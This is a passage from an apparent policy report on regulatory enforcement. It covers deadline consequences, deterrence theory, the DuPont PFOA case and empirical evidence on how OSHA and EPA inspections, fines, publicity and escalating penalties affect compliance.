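Stop orders also hurt people other than the firm, so regulators hesitate to use them on anything the public depends on. The FRA could issue emergency orders against railways without train control, but it warned in 2015 that closing routes could cause lasting disruption to passengers and freight. Regulators worldwide did ground the Boeing 737 MAX after its second crash, but airlines had other aircraft, while a commuter usually has only one railway line. A stop order is therefore most credible against one firm among many or a product with substitutes, and least credible against a whole industry that has missed the same deadline.

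A narrower order can avoid part of this problem. After the Bronx derailment, the FRA ordered the railway to add speed control to its signals and, until it did, to put a second crew member in the cab at certain locations. Trains kept running, and the railway had to pay for the extra staff until it finished the work.

Agreed penalties avoid an appeal. In a consent order like Takata's, the firm agrees in advance to the penalty for missing each deadline. The regulator then only has to show that the firm missed the target, and the firm has usually given up most of its grounds for contesting the amount. This is also fairly easy to reconcile with *Jarkesy*, since a party can waive its right to a jury.

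The weakness of agreed penalties is that the firm has to accept them. It will want something in return, such as later deadlines or a smaller payment now. Because it knows its production plans better than the regulator does, it can promise targets it was going to meet anyway. Agreed penalties also don't help if the firm runs out of money, as Takata did.

### When the agency is late

Regulators sometimes miss their own deadlines. The 2008 rail safety law also required the government to make passenger railways and the largest freight companies adopt a systematic programme for finding and reducing risks. The FRA published a rule for passenger railways in 2016 but repeatedly postponed its effective date, and no railway could violate the rule until it took effect. In June 2019 the FRA proposed a seventh delay. The NTSB calculated that, even with no further delay, full compliance would come fifteen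 years after the law was passed.

People harmed by this kind of delay can sometimes sue the agency, but a court that finds the agency late will usually just order it to follow a new timetable. By 1984 Congress had lost confidence in the EPA's handling of hazardous waste, so it tried a stronger remedy, amending the law to make certain consequences of a missed deadline automatic.

The amendments gave the EPA a series of dates for deciding how companies must treat different wastes before putting them in or on the ground. Under the "hard hammer", land disposal of a listed waste would become illegal if the agency had not set a treatment standard for it by 8 May 1990. If the EPA missed an earlier date, the "soft hammer" let companies keep putting the waste in landfills that met certain technical standards, provided they certified that no practical treatment was available. The EPA missed the earlier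 dates for many wastes, but it completed the remaining standards on 8 May 1990.

The comparison isn't perfect, because the EPA had also had more time by 1990. Still, the hard hammer changed companies' incentives. Companies normally benefit when a rule they dislike is delayed, but under the 1984 law, delay would have meant a total ban, so waste producers needed the EPA to finish on time.

Congress used the same device on the companies. Many landfills were operating on temporary permission while they waited for full permits. The amendments ended that permission on 8 November 1985 unless the site had applied for a full permit and certified that it met the rules on groundwater monitoring and financial cover. About two-thirds of the sites lost it. Because owners had to show compliance to stay open, the EPA did not have to prove a violation at each site.

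The main argument for setting agencies legal deadlines with consequences is that they otherwise risk little by delaying, while issuing an unpopular rule can lead to a lawsuit or a hostile hearing in Congress. Such deadlines also make it harder for a new administration to abandon a rule quietly, since it would have to persuade Congress to change the law.

There are good arguments against enforceable deadlines. An agency in a hurry may write a poor rule, or a weak one just to meet the date. Its staff will work on whatever has a deadline, even if they have since discovered a worse hazard. And Congress has to choose the consequence of a missed deadline years in advance, with less information than the agency will have later. The 1984 amendments partly addressed these problems by letting the EPA postpone a ban for up to two years if the country lacked the capacity to treat a waste.

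Congress also has to be willing to let the consequence happen. Companies could pay to treat most hazardous waste, so a ban on burying it untreated was credible. In 2015 the railways faced a fixed deadline with no exceptions, and Congress extended it two months before it arrived. An automatic speed limit for trains without the new system might have been easier to keep, because it would have slowed services without stopping them, and it would have applied at the DuPont curve.

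## When breaking the rule is cheaper than fixing the hazard

A firm may miss a deadline because it has calculated that risking the penalty costs less than the repair. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) treats breaking the law as this kind of choice. Enforcement also costs money, so Becker concluded that a society should aim for the amount of crime that minimises its total losses (Fleury 2019, *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*), and that amount is usually not zero.

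### The break-even penalty

In the simplest version of the model, a firm counts only money and does not mind risk. It delays a repair when the benefit of delay is greater than the expected penalty:

benefit of delay > probability of paying × penalty.

The factory that installed its equipment two years late saved about $2.85 million. If its managers think they have a 25% chance of paying, the penalty must exceed

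$2.85 million ÷ 0.25 = $11.4 million

before installing on time becomes the cheaper choice. If the law caps the penalty at $1 million, the firm gains from the delay even when it is certain to pay.

EPA's method gave a penalty of about $4.43 million for this factory, when the saving had grown to $3.33 million. That would deter only managers who put their chance of paying above 75%. *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) cites an estimate that only a third of frauds at large listed companies are ever detected. At those odds, a penalty has to be three times the gain to deter misconduct. A missed repair date should be easier to detect than a fraud, because the regulator already knows the firm, the hazard and the date, but an inspector still has to return to check.

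Repair costs also differ between firms. Heyes (1998), in *Making Things Stick*, a review of research on environmental enforcement, points out that the firms with the lowest costs comply first. If the expected penalty rises, the firms with the next-cheapest repairs comply too. If the penalty does not depend on the danger, the hazards that are most expensive to repair will be fixed last, however many people they threaten.

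### Why not make every penalty enormous?

A 10% chance of a $1,000 fine has the same expected cost as a certain fine of $100. Inspectors are expensive and raising a fine costs almost nothing, so a government might employ few inspectors and set very large fines. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, objected that people also choose how large an offence to commit. If a thief loses a hand for stealing $5, he might as well steal $5,000. Penalties therefore have to rise with the size of the offence, a principle known as marginal deterrence.

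The same is true of deadlines. If the penalty is $3 million for any late repair, whether a day late or two years late, it gives a firm that has already missed the date no reason to hurry. According to Heyes, once a firm has decided to break a rule, how far it goes depends on how fast the penalty grows, not on how large it is. OSHA's daily penalties normally accumulate for only the first 30 days.

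Very large penalties can also discourage a firm from owning up. When a firm spills chemicals, for example, the regulator wants it to report the spill and start cleaning up at once. Heyes argues that the penalty must be harsh enough to make firms prevent spills, but lenient enough that they don't hide the ones they fail to prevent.

Many firms could not pay a very large penalty. If the factory's owner has only $5 million, a $50 million penalty deters it no more than a $5 million one. The owner will delay installing the equipment unless it sees at least a 57% chance of having to pay, whereas a firm that could pay the full $50 million would install it on time at a 6% chance. Large companies can limit their losses in the same way by moving dangerous work into small subsidiaries. Courts sometimes make the parent company pay, but Heyes found too few cases to say how often. Compulsory liability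 insurance is another remedy because it makes the insurer's money available too.

Finally, regulators make mistakes, and a mistaken penalty does more damage if it is huge. Some firms may respond by leaving a useful line of business. *Optimal Regulatory Enforcement* (2024) includes this option in its model, along with rewards for firms with good records, and finds that the maximum penalty may then not be the best one.

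### Costs and people missing from the formula

A regulator's penalty is often a small part of what a firm stands to lose, as it was for GM in the ignition switch case. When customers can sue, a firm may have good reason to fix a hazard even if the civil penalty is trivial.

The evidence on reputation is less consistent. Heyes cites an estimate that damage to reputation makes up 86% of the penalty for an environmental prosecution in the United States. But *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026), a study of the chemical company DuPont, cites finance research that found little such damage when the victims are outsiders rather than the firm's customers or investors. These findings conflict because pollution mostly harms outsiders. The second seems more plausible for a company whose customers live far from its factories, because the pollution hardly affects them.

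Managers also have their own interests, since they may earn a bonus from this year's profits and leave before the penalty arrives. Admati and colleagues argue that shareholders can undo much of the effect of penalising managers personally. In their model, a manager divides effort between an activity that benefits society and one that harms it, and the shareholders design the manager's pay to maximise profit. If the government fines the manager for the harmful activity, the shareholders can offer the manager a larger stake in the company, buy insurance against the fine, or promise to cover it.

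Since May 2025 the US Department of Justice has promised not to charge companies that report their own crimes, cooperate fully and put matters right. Using their model, Admati and colleagues find that deep penalty discounts of this kind can increase total harm. The misconduct may end sooner, but it is more profitable while it lasts, so the firm does more of it. These results depend on the assumption that enforcement is too weak to make misconduct unprofitable. Where penalties are already high enough to deter most firms, a discount for reporting is less risky.

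### Why firms comply more than the formula predicts

Becker's model implies that firms will widely ignore rules with small and rare penalties. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington argued that US environmental enforcement did not fit this prediction. As Heyes and Rickman summarise the puzzle in *Regulatory dealing*, firms complied much of the time even though EPA rarely pursued the violations it saw and the expected penalty for those it did pursue was small compared with the cost of complying.

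Harrington's explanation was that a violation today affects how the regulator treats the firm tomorrow. The regulator keeps a trusted group of firms, which it seldom inspects, and a watched group, which it inspects often and fines heavily. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the idea with these numbers:

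| | Trusted group | Watched group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of inspection in each period | 20% | 50% |
| Fine if an inspector finds a violation | 50 | 300 |
| Expected fine for violating | 10 | 150 |
| Possible move after an inspection | A violator joins the watched group | A firm in compliance has a 90% chance of rejoining the trusted group |

Complying costs 200 per period. A watched firm that thought only about the present would therefore violate and accept an expected fine of 150. But suppose it looks ahead, and counts a cost in the next period at 90% of the same cost now. Its total expected costs, starting in the watched group, are

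- 2,000 if it always complies;
- 1,500 if it never complies;
- about 877 if it complies while watched and violates while trusted.

The last plan is by far the cheapest. The firm pays 200 to avoid an expected fine of 150 because complying also gives it a chance to return to the trusted group, where violations cost it very little. Economists call this effect leverage.

A regulator's leverage depends on forgiving past violations as well as punishing them. If a watched firm in compliance has only a 10% chance of rejoining the trusted group after an inspection, the last plan costs about 1,737 and the firm does better by never complying. A regulator that never forgives a violation can therefore lose its influence over the firms it watches most closely.

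The model also has the awkward result that trusted firms break the rules and only watched firms comply. With these numbers, a firm would be in the watched group, and so comply, only about 31% of the time. That is better than never complying, but well below the high compliance that Harrington wanted to explain. However, Cason and Gangadharan chose the numbers to give people clear incentives, and a regulator could choose better ones.

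In their experiment, 114 students made the firm's decisions. With the numbers above, the students complied 63% of the time in the watched group and 11% in the trusted group, where the model predicts 100% and 0%. They responded to the incentives, but much less sharply than the model predicts. Students playing for about $13 are a weak guide to how a chemical company behaves, but the result suggests that the mechanism does not require perfect foresight.

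The theory has weaknesses too. Raymond (1999) showed in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* that Harrington's result may not hold if firms differ and the regulator does not know their costs. In *A dissolving paradox*, Nyborg and Telle doubt that there is much of a puzzle. They found that minor violations in Norway were common and the authorities were lenient about them, while serious violations were rarer and carried a credible threat of harsh punishment, much as Becker's model would predict. Official rates may also overstate compliance. Heyes notes that firms are often counted as "compliant" simply because no inspector has established a violation, so the published rate can rise when inspections fall.

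Regulators treat repeat violators more harshly, which Shimshack and Ward (2018) describe as standard practice at OSHA, EPA and several other US agencies. According to *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2018), EPA can designate a plant that repeatedly breaks air pollution rules a high-priority violator, and such plants face high fines. Firms may therefore spend more on compliance early on to build a good reputation with the regulator (Gray and Shadbegian, 2005).

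### Starting with persuasion

In Harrington's model the regulator moves firms between groups by a fixed rule. The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed leaving more to officials' judgement in their book *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They describe enforcement as a pyramid. At the base, where most cases should end, an inspector explains the problem and tries to persuade the firm to fix it. A firm that does not respond gets a warning, then a civil penalty, then a criminal prosecution, and may finally lose its licence.

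They argue for beginning gently because firms break rules for different reasons. Some have misunderstood the law or organised the work badly, and would fix the hazard if someone pointed it out. An immediate penalty can make these firms resentful and less willing to show inspectors their problems. But a firm that calculates as Becker described would exploit a regulator that only used persuasion. The severe sanctions at the top are meant to make persuasion work at the bottom, and an official who can credibly threaten them should rarely need to use them.

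The main objection is that the regulator may never escalate. Each step takes more staff time and brings a greater risk of losing in court, while one more warning always looks reasonable, and firms notice this. Before the Upper Big Branch explosion, mine operators had little reason to fear MSHA's unused power against repeat violators. A threat to revoke a licence is even less credible if the public depends on the firm, as with the railways.

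Leniency can also be deliberate. Heyes and Rickman suggest that an agency may overlook a violation at one of a company's plants in return for better compliance at another. That may be a sensible bargain, but outsiders can't easily distinguish it from weak enforcement. If a citizens' group sues over the overlooked violation, it may undermine the bargain and reduce compliance overall.

An agency can make escalation more credible by committing to it in advance, as with OSHA's multipliers for repeat violations or the agreed penalties in a consent order. Escalation also takes several rounds, and some hazards are too urgent for that. An inspector who finds miners in immediate danger should order them out instead of starting with advice.

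### DuPont's choice in 1984

Lawsuits against DuPont made thousands of its internal documents public, and Shapira and Zingales used them to reconstruct a decision much like the one in Becker's model. DuPont used the chemical PFOA, or C8, to make the non-stick coating Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. By the early 1960s its chief toxicologist had found that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. By the end of the 1970s the company knew that PFOA does not break down in the environment and builds up in the human body.

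In 1981 DuPont's supplier, 3M, reported birth defects in rats. DuPont monitored the babies of seven women who had worked with PFOA, and two of the babies had defects of the eyes and nostrils. DuPont moved women out of the PFOA unit but did not alert the authorities or the people living nearby. In 1984 its employees quietly collected tap water from around the plant and found PFOA in it.

DuPont executives met that May to decide whether to stop using PFOA, keep using it but incinerate the waste, or carry on as before. They understood that the company's medical and legal departments wanted to stop. They carried on, and DuPont later more than doubled its production of PFOA.

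Shapira and Zingales estimated what each course was worth in 1984:

| Item | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|
| Future profits from using PFOA | About $1.1 billion |
| Building and running the incinerator | $18.8 million |
| Harm to the health of 70,000 people near the plant | $369 million |
| Legal costs that DuPont eventually paid | About $100 million |

The estimate of harm is deliberately low, because it covers only six diseases and leaves out environmental damage. Even so, the incinerator was clearly worth building from society's point of view. For DuPont it was worth building only if the chance of having to pay the legal costs was above

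$18.8 million ÷ $100 million = about 19%.

The threshold might be even lower, because the $18.8 million covers running the incinerator forever. Over the 29 years that DuPont kept using PFOA, the cost would have been nearer $15 million and the threshold about 15%.

DuPont's legal costs came to more than $1.1 billion, but it paid most of them decades after the decision. The largest, a $670 million settlement in 2017, was worth only about $31 million in 1984 at the study's 9.8% interest rate. If DuPont had expected to pay the whole $1.1 billion within five years, a 3% chance of paying would have been enough to justify the incinerator.

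The regulators' penalties would not have changed DuPont's decision even if the company had been certain to pay them. West Virginia fined DuPont $200,000 in 1997, and EPA settled with it for $16.5 million in 2005. Discounted to 1984, the EPA settlement was worth about $2.3 million, an eighth of the cost of the incinerator. It was also for failing to disclose information, not for the pollution itself. The US chemicals law of 1976 let companies keep using existing chemicals unless EPA had evidence of a substantial risk, and most of the evidence on PFOA was in DuPont's own files. EPA had therefore set no deadline for DuPont to comply.

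Shapira and Zingales think executives would have estimated their chance of paying at less than 19%. Their best evidence is a 1991 EPA amnesty for chemical companies that had failed to report risks. It brought in 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years, so a company in 1984 could have seen that others were withholding reports without being caught.

They also list four pieces of bad luck for DuPont. A lawyer who normally defended chemical companies took the case against it. DuPont's own lawyers had written candid emails without realising that a court could obtain them. West Virginia had just begun to let people sue for the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. The victims' lawyers spent settlement money on a health study of about 65,000 people, which linked PFOA to disease. If each event had a 50% chance, the chance of all four was about 6%.

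This calculation is less convincing. Almost any sequence of events looks unlikely if someone breaks it into enough steps, and other routes could have led to a lawsuit. Some of the four events also increased the bill but were not necessary for it. A fair estimate would include the chance of paying a smaller amount for some other reason.

The documents don't show that anyone at DuPont made this calculation. The memo from the 1984 meeting recorded a consensus that PFOA "does not pose a health hazard at low level chronic exposure". Some executives may have believed that, although the memo left out important findings. The study shows that continuing to pollute could have been the profitable choice and that the company knew enough to see the danger, but it can't show which of these considerations decided the matter.

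The executives had little to fear personally. By 2003, when the national press took an interest, 19 of the 29 people on the 1984 board had died or retired. Shapira and Zingales found no coverage linking the other ten to PFOA.

Shapira and Zingales doubt that larger penalties alone would have helped, because a company with more to lose also has more reason to hide what it knows. A DuPont lawyer ran workshops on what employees should not write down about PFOA, and in 1991 executives put off a health study until "after we are sued". Shapira and Zingales would instead change how courts add interest to old claims, so that companies gain less by delaying payment. They would also give whistleblowers a share of what a polluter pays. One DuPont employee later admitted keeping quiet to protect the wage that supported a family, and a large enough reward might have changed that decision.

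## What studies have measured about penalties and safety

Inspectors often visit workplaces that have just had a bad year for injuries, and they fine the ones where they find violations. A bad year is partly bad luck, so injuries at those workplaces would probably have fallen the next year without an inspection. A researcher who compares injuries before and after a fine will therefore overestimate its effect. Comparing fined firms with unfined ones underestimates the effect, because fined firms are usually more dangerous to begin with. Some researchers have avoided both problems by studying inspections that a regulator assigned at random. Most of the evidence on fines themselves comes from weaker comparisons, because regulators don't assign fines at random.

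### Inspections with and without penalties

Early data from US factories seemed to fit Becker's prediction that penalties deter. *Do OSHA Inspections Reduce Injuries?* covers 6,842 large manufacturing plants between 1979 and 1985. Injuries fell by 22% in the few years after an inspection that led to a penalty, but did not change after an inspection without one. The estimated effect across the whole sample was only about 2%, presumably because OSHA penalised few of the plants in any one year.

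In *The Declining Effects of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injuries, 1979 to 1998*, Gray and Mendeloff (2004) applied the same model to later years to estimate how much an inspection with a penalty reduced injuries serious enough to make a worker miss work. The published figures differ slightly from those in their earlier draft, but the effect disappears over time in both.

| Period | Reduction in the draft | Reduction as published |
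|---|---|---|
| 1979–85 | 15% | 19% |
| 1987–91 | 8% | 11% |
| 1992–98 | 1% | 1% |

The 1% effect is too small to distinguish from zero. Gray and Mendeloff checked whether the type of inspection, the size of the workplace or the industry explained the decline, but the effect had shrunk in nearly every group, and they could not fully account for it. Congress had raised the maximum penalty for a serious violation to $7,000 in 1990, so the effect was smallest in the years when OSHA could impose its largest penalties. This pattern counts against the view that the amount of the penalty is what matters, but too much else changed over those two decades to conclude that higher penalties are useless.

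The average for the 1990s combines workplaces with different results. Mendeloff and Gray (2005) reported that from 1992 to 1998, inspections with penalties still had some effect at smaller workplaces but none at those with more than 250 workers. A $7,000 penalty is trivial for a large plant, and that may fully explain the difference. Another possibility, which Mendeloff and Gray describe, is that inspections work by making managers pay attention to safety. If so, even a small fine can help at a workshop whose owner had not thought about the hazard, but it adds little at a plant that already employs safety staff.

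The effect may also have returned. Among Pennsylvania manufacturers between 1998 and 2005, inspections with penalties reduced injuries by 19–24% a year over the following two years. There was no such reduction after inspections without penalties, or at workplaces with fewer than 20 employees or, again, more than 250. These figures come from one state and a different set of injury records, so they don't show that inspections became more effective nationally.

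All of these comparisons have the same flaw. An inspector who imposes no penalty has usually found nothing serious to penalise, so there may have been little for the employer to fix and no reason for injuries to fall. The comparisons therefore do not measure what happens when an inspector finds a serious hazard and only warns the employer. To measure that, a regulator would have to fine some employers and only warn others for the same violation.

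### Inspections by lottery

California chose some workplaces for inspection at random, which let researchers measure the effect of inspections more reliably. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower costs for compensating injured workers. The researchers found no harm to employment, wages, sales, credit ratings or the firms' survival.

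Levine also told the committee that inspections save employers billions of dollars a year. That is a large claim to base on about 400 inspections in one state, because serious injuries are infrequent and a few bad accidents can shift the result.

The same three researchers later studied a much larger set of randomly chosen inspections, from a programme OSHA ran between 2001 and 2010. The programme sent inspectors to workplaces, excluding construction sites, with two to four times the average US injury rate. OSHA often chose among these workplaces at random, which gave the researchers a sample of 13,251. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded the work, reported that workplaces chosen for inspection had 3% fewer injuries involving days away from work than those not chosen, over the year of the inspection and the next three. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a difference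 this large about 7% of the time. Researchers usually want that figure below 5%, so Arnold Ventures called the result highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence.

The lottery understates the effect of an inspection, because OSHA reached only about 80% of the workplaces it had chosen and later inspected 24% of those it had not. The researchers were therefore comparing a group with many inspections to a group with some. A rough correction divides the 3% by the gap between the two inspection rates:

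3% ÷ (0.80 − 0.24) = about 5%.

The published estimate is higher still. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) found that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries (9%) over the next five years. Arnold Ventures had estimated 0.8 fewer over about four years, without correcting for inspections in the comparison group. The longer follow-up presumably accounts for part of the difference. Because the estimate can triple with the method of calculation, the 9% figure is only approximate.

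Inspections look like good value even on the lower estimate. An inspection under this programme cost OSHA about $3,400, or about $4,250 for each serious injury avoided on the lower estimate and about $1,400 on the higher one, not counting employers' repair costs.

This is the best evidence that enforcement reduces injuries, because inspections were assigned at random. Fines were not, however. Inspected employers also received advice and orders to fix hazards, and the inspection itself may have alarmed them, so the effect of the fines cannot be separated from these other influences.

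### Two reviews with different verdicts

In *A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety regulatory enforcement*, Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues (2016) reviewed 43 studies selected from 11,947 search results. They found strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries and moderate evidence that inspections without penalties have no effect, according to a summary by the Institute for Work & Health, the Canadian research organisation where Tompa works. They also found moderate evidence that an employer's first inspection improves compliance the most. They found no evidence that advisory visits work, though Tompa thought more extensive programmes might.

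Tompa and colleagues counted an order to correct a hazard as a type of penalty, as the trade magazine OHS Canada pointed out. An inspection "with a penalty" may therefore have cost the employer only the repair. This weakens the review as evidence for fines, but it is encouraging for regulators that rely on abatement orders, because the reviewers concluded that orders alone made workplaces safer.

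A 2013 review for Cochrane, a network best known for assessing medical evidence, was more cautious. *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries* covers 23 studies, only two of them randomised trials. The reviewers found that inspections reduce injuries in the long term, by an uncertain amount, and that the effect of fines is uncertain. They rated all the evidence as low or very low quality. Workers in the studies supported enforcement but doubted that it worked, because inspections are rare and an employer can fix a violation temporarily to mislead the inspector.

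The two reviews probably draw on many of the same studies and differ mainly in how much proof they require. Cochrane reviewers mark down evidence from non-randomised studies, while Tompa and colleagues gave more weight to such evidence when the results were consistent. Evidence from the federal lottery has since made the more optimistic reading on inspections easier to defend. Cochrane's caution about fines still seems right, because researchers in both reviews could not fully separate the effect of a fine from that of the violation that led to it.

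New safety rules had less effect on injuries than enforcement did, according to the Institute for Work & Health, although some of the studies may have been too early to detect a change. Smoking bans were an exception, with strong evidence that they reduced exposure to second-hand smoke. Tompa suggested that this was partly because anyone can see whether a workplace is obeying a smoking ban.

### What one mill's fine does to the others

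A regulator can't inspect every firm, so much of a fine's value depends on its effect on firms that weren't fined. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, measured this effect for 217 large US pulp and paper mills, using each mill's monthly water pollution reports. In an average month, a little over 2% of the mills exceeded their limits.

After a regulator fined one mill, the chance of a violation across the state was about two-thirds lower the following year. The fine's effect on mills in general accounted for a reduction of about 64%, and any extra response by the fined mill raised the total to only 67%. The general effect fell to about 27% in the second year. Shimshack and Ward conclude that mill managers watch neighbouring mills and revise their view of how tough the regulator is. Earlier researchers looked only at the fined plant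 and so missed most of the benefit.

Formal orders and notices without a fine had no detectable effect. This is hard to reconcile with Tompa and colleagues' findings on workplace orders. One possible reason is that an order after a workplace inspection usually concerns a hazard the inspector has just seen and can check again, while a notice to a paper mill may concern last month's discharge.

The mills measured their own pollution, so fines could have led them to falsify reports instead of polluting less. Shimshack and Ward checked for this by testing whether mills reported more violations when an inspector was present, and found no significant difference. Employees who falsified a report also risked prison, whereas the company paid the fine for polluting. The timing of the fines is a bigger concern, because only eight of the 23 regulators in the sample issued any fines for these pollutants,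 and a state may start fining mills when a new governor or a public scandal has already made managers nervous. A simple comparison of years after a fine with other years gives a reduction of 62%, so the result doesn't depend on elaborate statistics, but this comparison has the same timing problem.

### Press releases about violations

Managers can learn from a fine at a nearby workplace only if they hear about it. In May 2009 OSHA told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever the penalties from an inspection passed a threshold. The threshold was $40,000 in seven regions and $45,000 in the other three. The office covering Gainesville, Georgia, already had a similar rule that April, when inspectors proposed $73,275 in penalties at a poultry plant there. The local newspaper ran the story the same day.

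*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used the penalty threshold for press releases as a natural experiment. An employer with $41,000 in penalties is probably no more dangerous than one with $39,000, but only the larger penalty led to a press release. Johnson compared what happened next at other workplaces near employers just above and just below the threshold. Because the penalties were almost the same, any difference should come from the publicity.

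A press release led to 73% fewer violations at workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres. The effect was weaker up to 50 kilometres away, and fewer workers were injured or killed, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy. Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release, but this estimate is the least certain part of the work. Johnson's 2017 draft reported the same 73% reduction but equated a press release to 40 or more inspections, so the conversion depends heavily on its assumptions.

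The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) reports that the improvement occurred only in areas with strong unions. Johnson thinks that bad publicity gives workers something to bargain with, and that unions help them use it. If managers had only learned that OSHA was strict, the improvement should also have occurred where unions were weak. Publicity may therefore do much less in an industry where workers have little bargaining power, unless customers or investors apply the pressure instead. Duke gives the example of Starbucks, which dropped a flavouring manufacturer a week after a press release about the manufacturer's safety violations.

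OSHA had not publicly announced the threshold, so employers could not negotiate their penalties down to just under $40,000 to avoid press coverage. This strengthens the experiment, but it also means that Johnson measured the effect of something new and unexpected. Local editors may lose interest once such press releases become routine, and there are now fewer local newspapers to print them.

The Institute for Work & Health found that general deterrence, meaning the mere chance of an inspection, is less effective than a direct penalty. The paper-mill and press-release results conflict with this finding less than they seem to, because a manager who has just read about a competitor's fine is in a different position from one who only knows that an inspector might come one day. Tompa similarly suggested that regulators could strengthen general deterrence by publicising violations and making employers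 more aware of what they cost.

### How much the amount matters

Shimshack and Ward also estimated that a 1% larger fine reduced violations across the state by a further 0.11%, so doubling a fine would reduce them by only about 7%. Whether the regulator fined anyone at all mattered far more than the size of the fine. These estimates apply to the range of fines in their data, and a fine too small to notice would presumably be less effective.

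Raising the maximum legal penalty can also help reduce violations. Shimshack and Ward cite research by Sarah Stafford, who found that hazardous-waste violations fell after the maximum rose. Stafford had no data on the penalties firms received, so the result could reflect either higher fines or the fear of them.

The 78% rise in OSHA's maximum penalties in 2016 would be a good test of whether higher penalties reduce injuries, but no one seems to have published an estimate of its effect. Several states with their own programmes argued that they did not have to match the increase, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Penalties for State OSHA Programs May Increase* (2017). A researcher may be able to compare injuries in those states with injuries in states where the federal maximums applied at once.

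More recently, *Heterogeneous Effects of Regulatory Enforcement* (Watson, 2025) studied how fines affect the firms that pay them. It matched each fined plant with similar unfined ones, using only plants that had received surprise OSHA inspections.

| Size of fine | Employment | Chance of closing |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $100 per worker | Up about 5% | Down by half |
| More than $100 per worker | Down about 1% | Up 70% |

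The average OSHA fine is roughly $5,000, which is unlikely to close a factory by itself. Watson's explanation is that OSHA imposes low fines for hazards that are cheap to fix and high fines for hazards that are expensive to fix. The average fine is $12 per worker for lead violations, which an employer can often fix by laundering contaminated clothes, and $6,500 per worker for methylene chloride, a solvent that requires air filters and monitoring. Forcing a manager to make a cheap repair may save the company money, because injuries are costly. Plants with high fines had to pay new recruits 4.4% more, which suggests that workers had heard about the fines.

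Watson did not measure injuries, and matching cannot rule out that the plants with the worst violations were badly run and already heading for closure. But the results suggest why a small fine can work even when the expected penalty is tiny. Some managers leave hazards alone because they have misjudged the costs, not because they have weighed them and accepted the risk.

There is less evidence for large companies. Watson cites earlier research showing that when regulators fine large listed companies, the companies' market value usually falls by about the amount of the fine. This implies little added damage to their reputation, so any deterrence has to come from the fine itself. Large firms do still respond to enforcement. *When and why do plants comply?* (2005), a study of air pollution from 116 pulp and paper mills between 1979 and 1990, found that mills belonging to larger firms responded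 less than other mills to inspections but more to other enforcement actions.

None of this research isolates the effect of penalties as large as those that GM, Takata and Ford agreed to pay. There have been few such penalties, and each came with recalls, lawsuits, new managers or an outside monitor, any of which could have changed the company's behaviour. The absence of an OSHA effect at workplaces with more than 250 employees is a poor substitute, though sometimes the closest available, because the failure of a $7,000 penalty to change a large factory's behaviour is almost no evidence about the effect of a $100 million penalty.

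### Higher fines for repeat violators

EPA's list of high-priority violators puts Harrington's idea of leverage into practice. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer give the example of a Texas oil refinery that was added to the list in 2011, after a wrongly closed valve caused a leak. The following year, the refinery was fined twice as much for a small release as it had been for similar releases before. It left the list in 2013 after making two investments in pollution control.

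Blundell and colleagues studied the overall effect of such escalation using seven years of records from nearly every plant in the most polluting US industries. EPA was unlikely to abolish its list for an experiment, so they used plants' past decisions to estimate how much managers wanted to avoid each kind of enforcement. On average, managers were as averse to three months on the list as to a fine of $10,900. The researchers then simulated a system in which every violator faced the same fines, whatever its record.

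Blundell and colleagues estimate that without escalating fines, pollution damage would rise by 164% if total fines stayed the same. Keeping damage at its current level would require raising fines by 519%. Escalation is efficient because most plants fix the problem before they reach the highest fines, so the regulator rarely has to collect them. Making fines rise even more steeply for plants listed as high-priority violators would achieve little more.

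These results come from simulations, so their accuracy depends on the model. Blundell and colleagues had no detailed pollution data for most of the plants and had to assume that managers correctly predict how EPA will treat them. If managers underestimate how quickly fines rise, the threat of higher fines would have less effect than the model implies. The direction of the result is easy to believe, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

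### Choosing whom to inspect

Escalation requires officials to treat firms differently, and they must also decide whether to do so when they choose where to send inspectors. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat on an experiment with 960 industrial plants. The regulator could close a plant or have its utilities cut off, but it had too few inspectors.

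The researchers gave the regulator the resources to inspect 481 of the plants more often and left inspections of the other 479 unchanged. Each of the 481 was to receive a visit in the first quarter of the year and have a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three visits a year, according to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, from the research network J-PAL. The regulator had to assign the extra visits at random instead of choosing the plants itself.

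Compliance barely improved when added random visits more than doubled the number of inspections. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator chose. When the regulator decided where to go, it visited half of the plants less than once a year and might visit those it expected to pollute most ten times. Duflo and colleagues estimated from a model that inspections the regulator chose produced three times as much abatement as the same number of random ones. They also found that the regulator had poor information about which plants were polluting, so better monitoring could have made its inspections more effective.

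Random inspections prevented injuries in the United States, but OSHA had already done most of the targeting by choosing only from workplaces with very high injury rates. Even within that group, Johnson and colleagues calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by using machine learning to pick the workplaces where an inspection would help most. Picking the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have done nearly as well, which is useful for an agency without the staff to run a complicated model.

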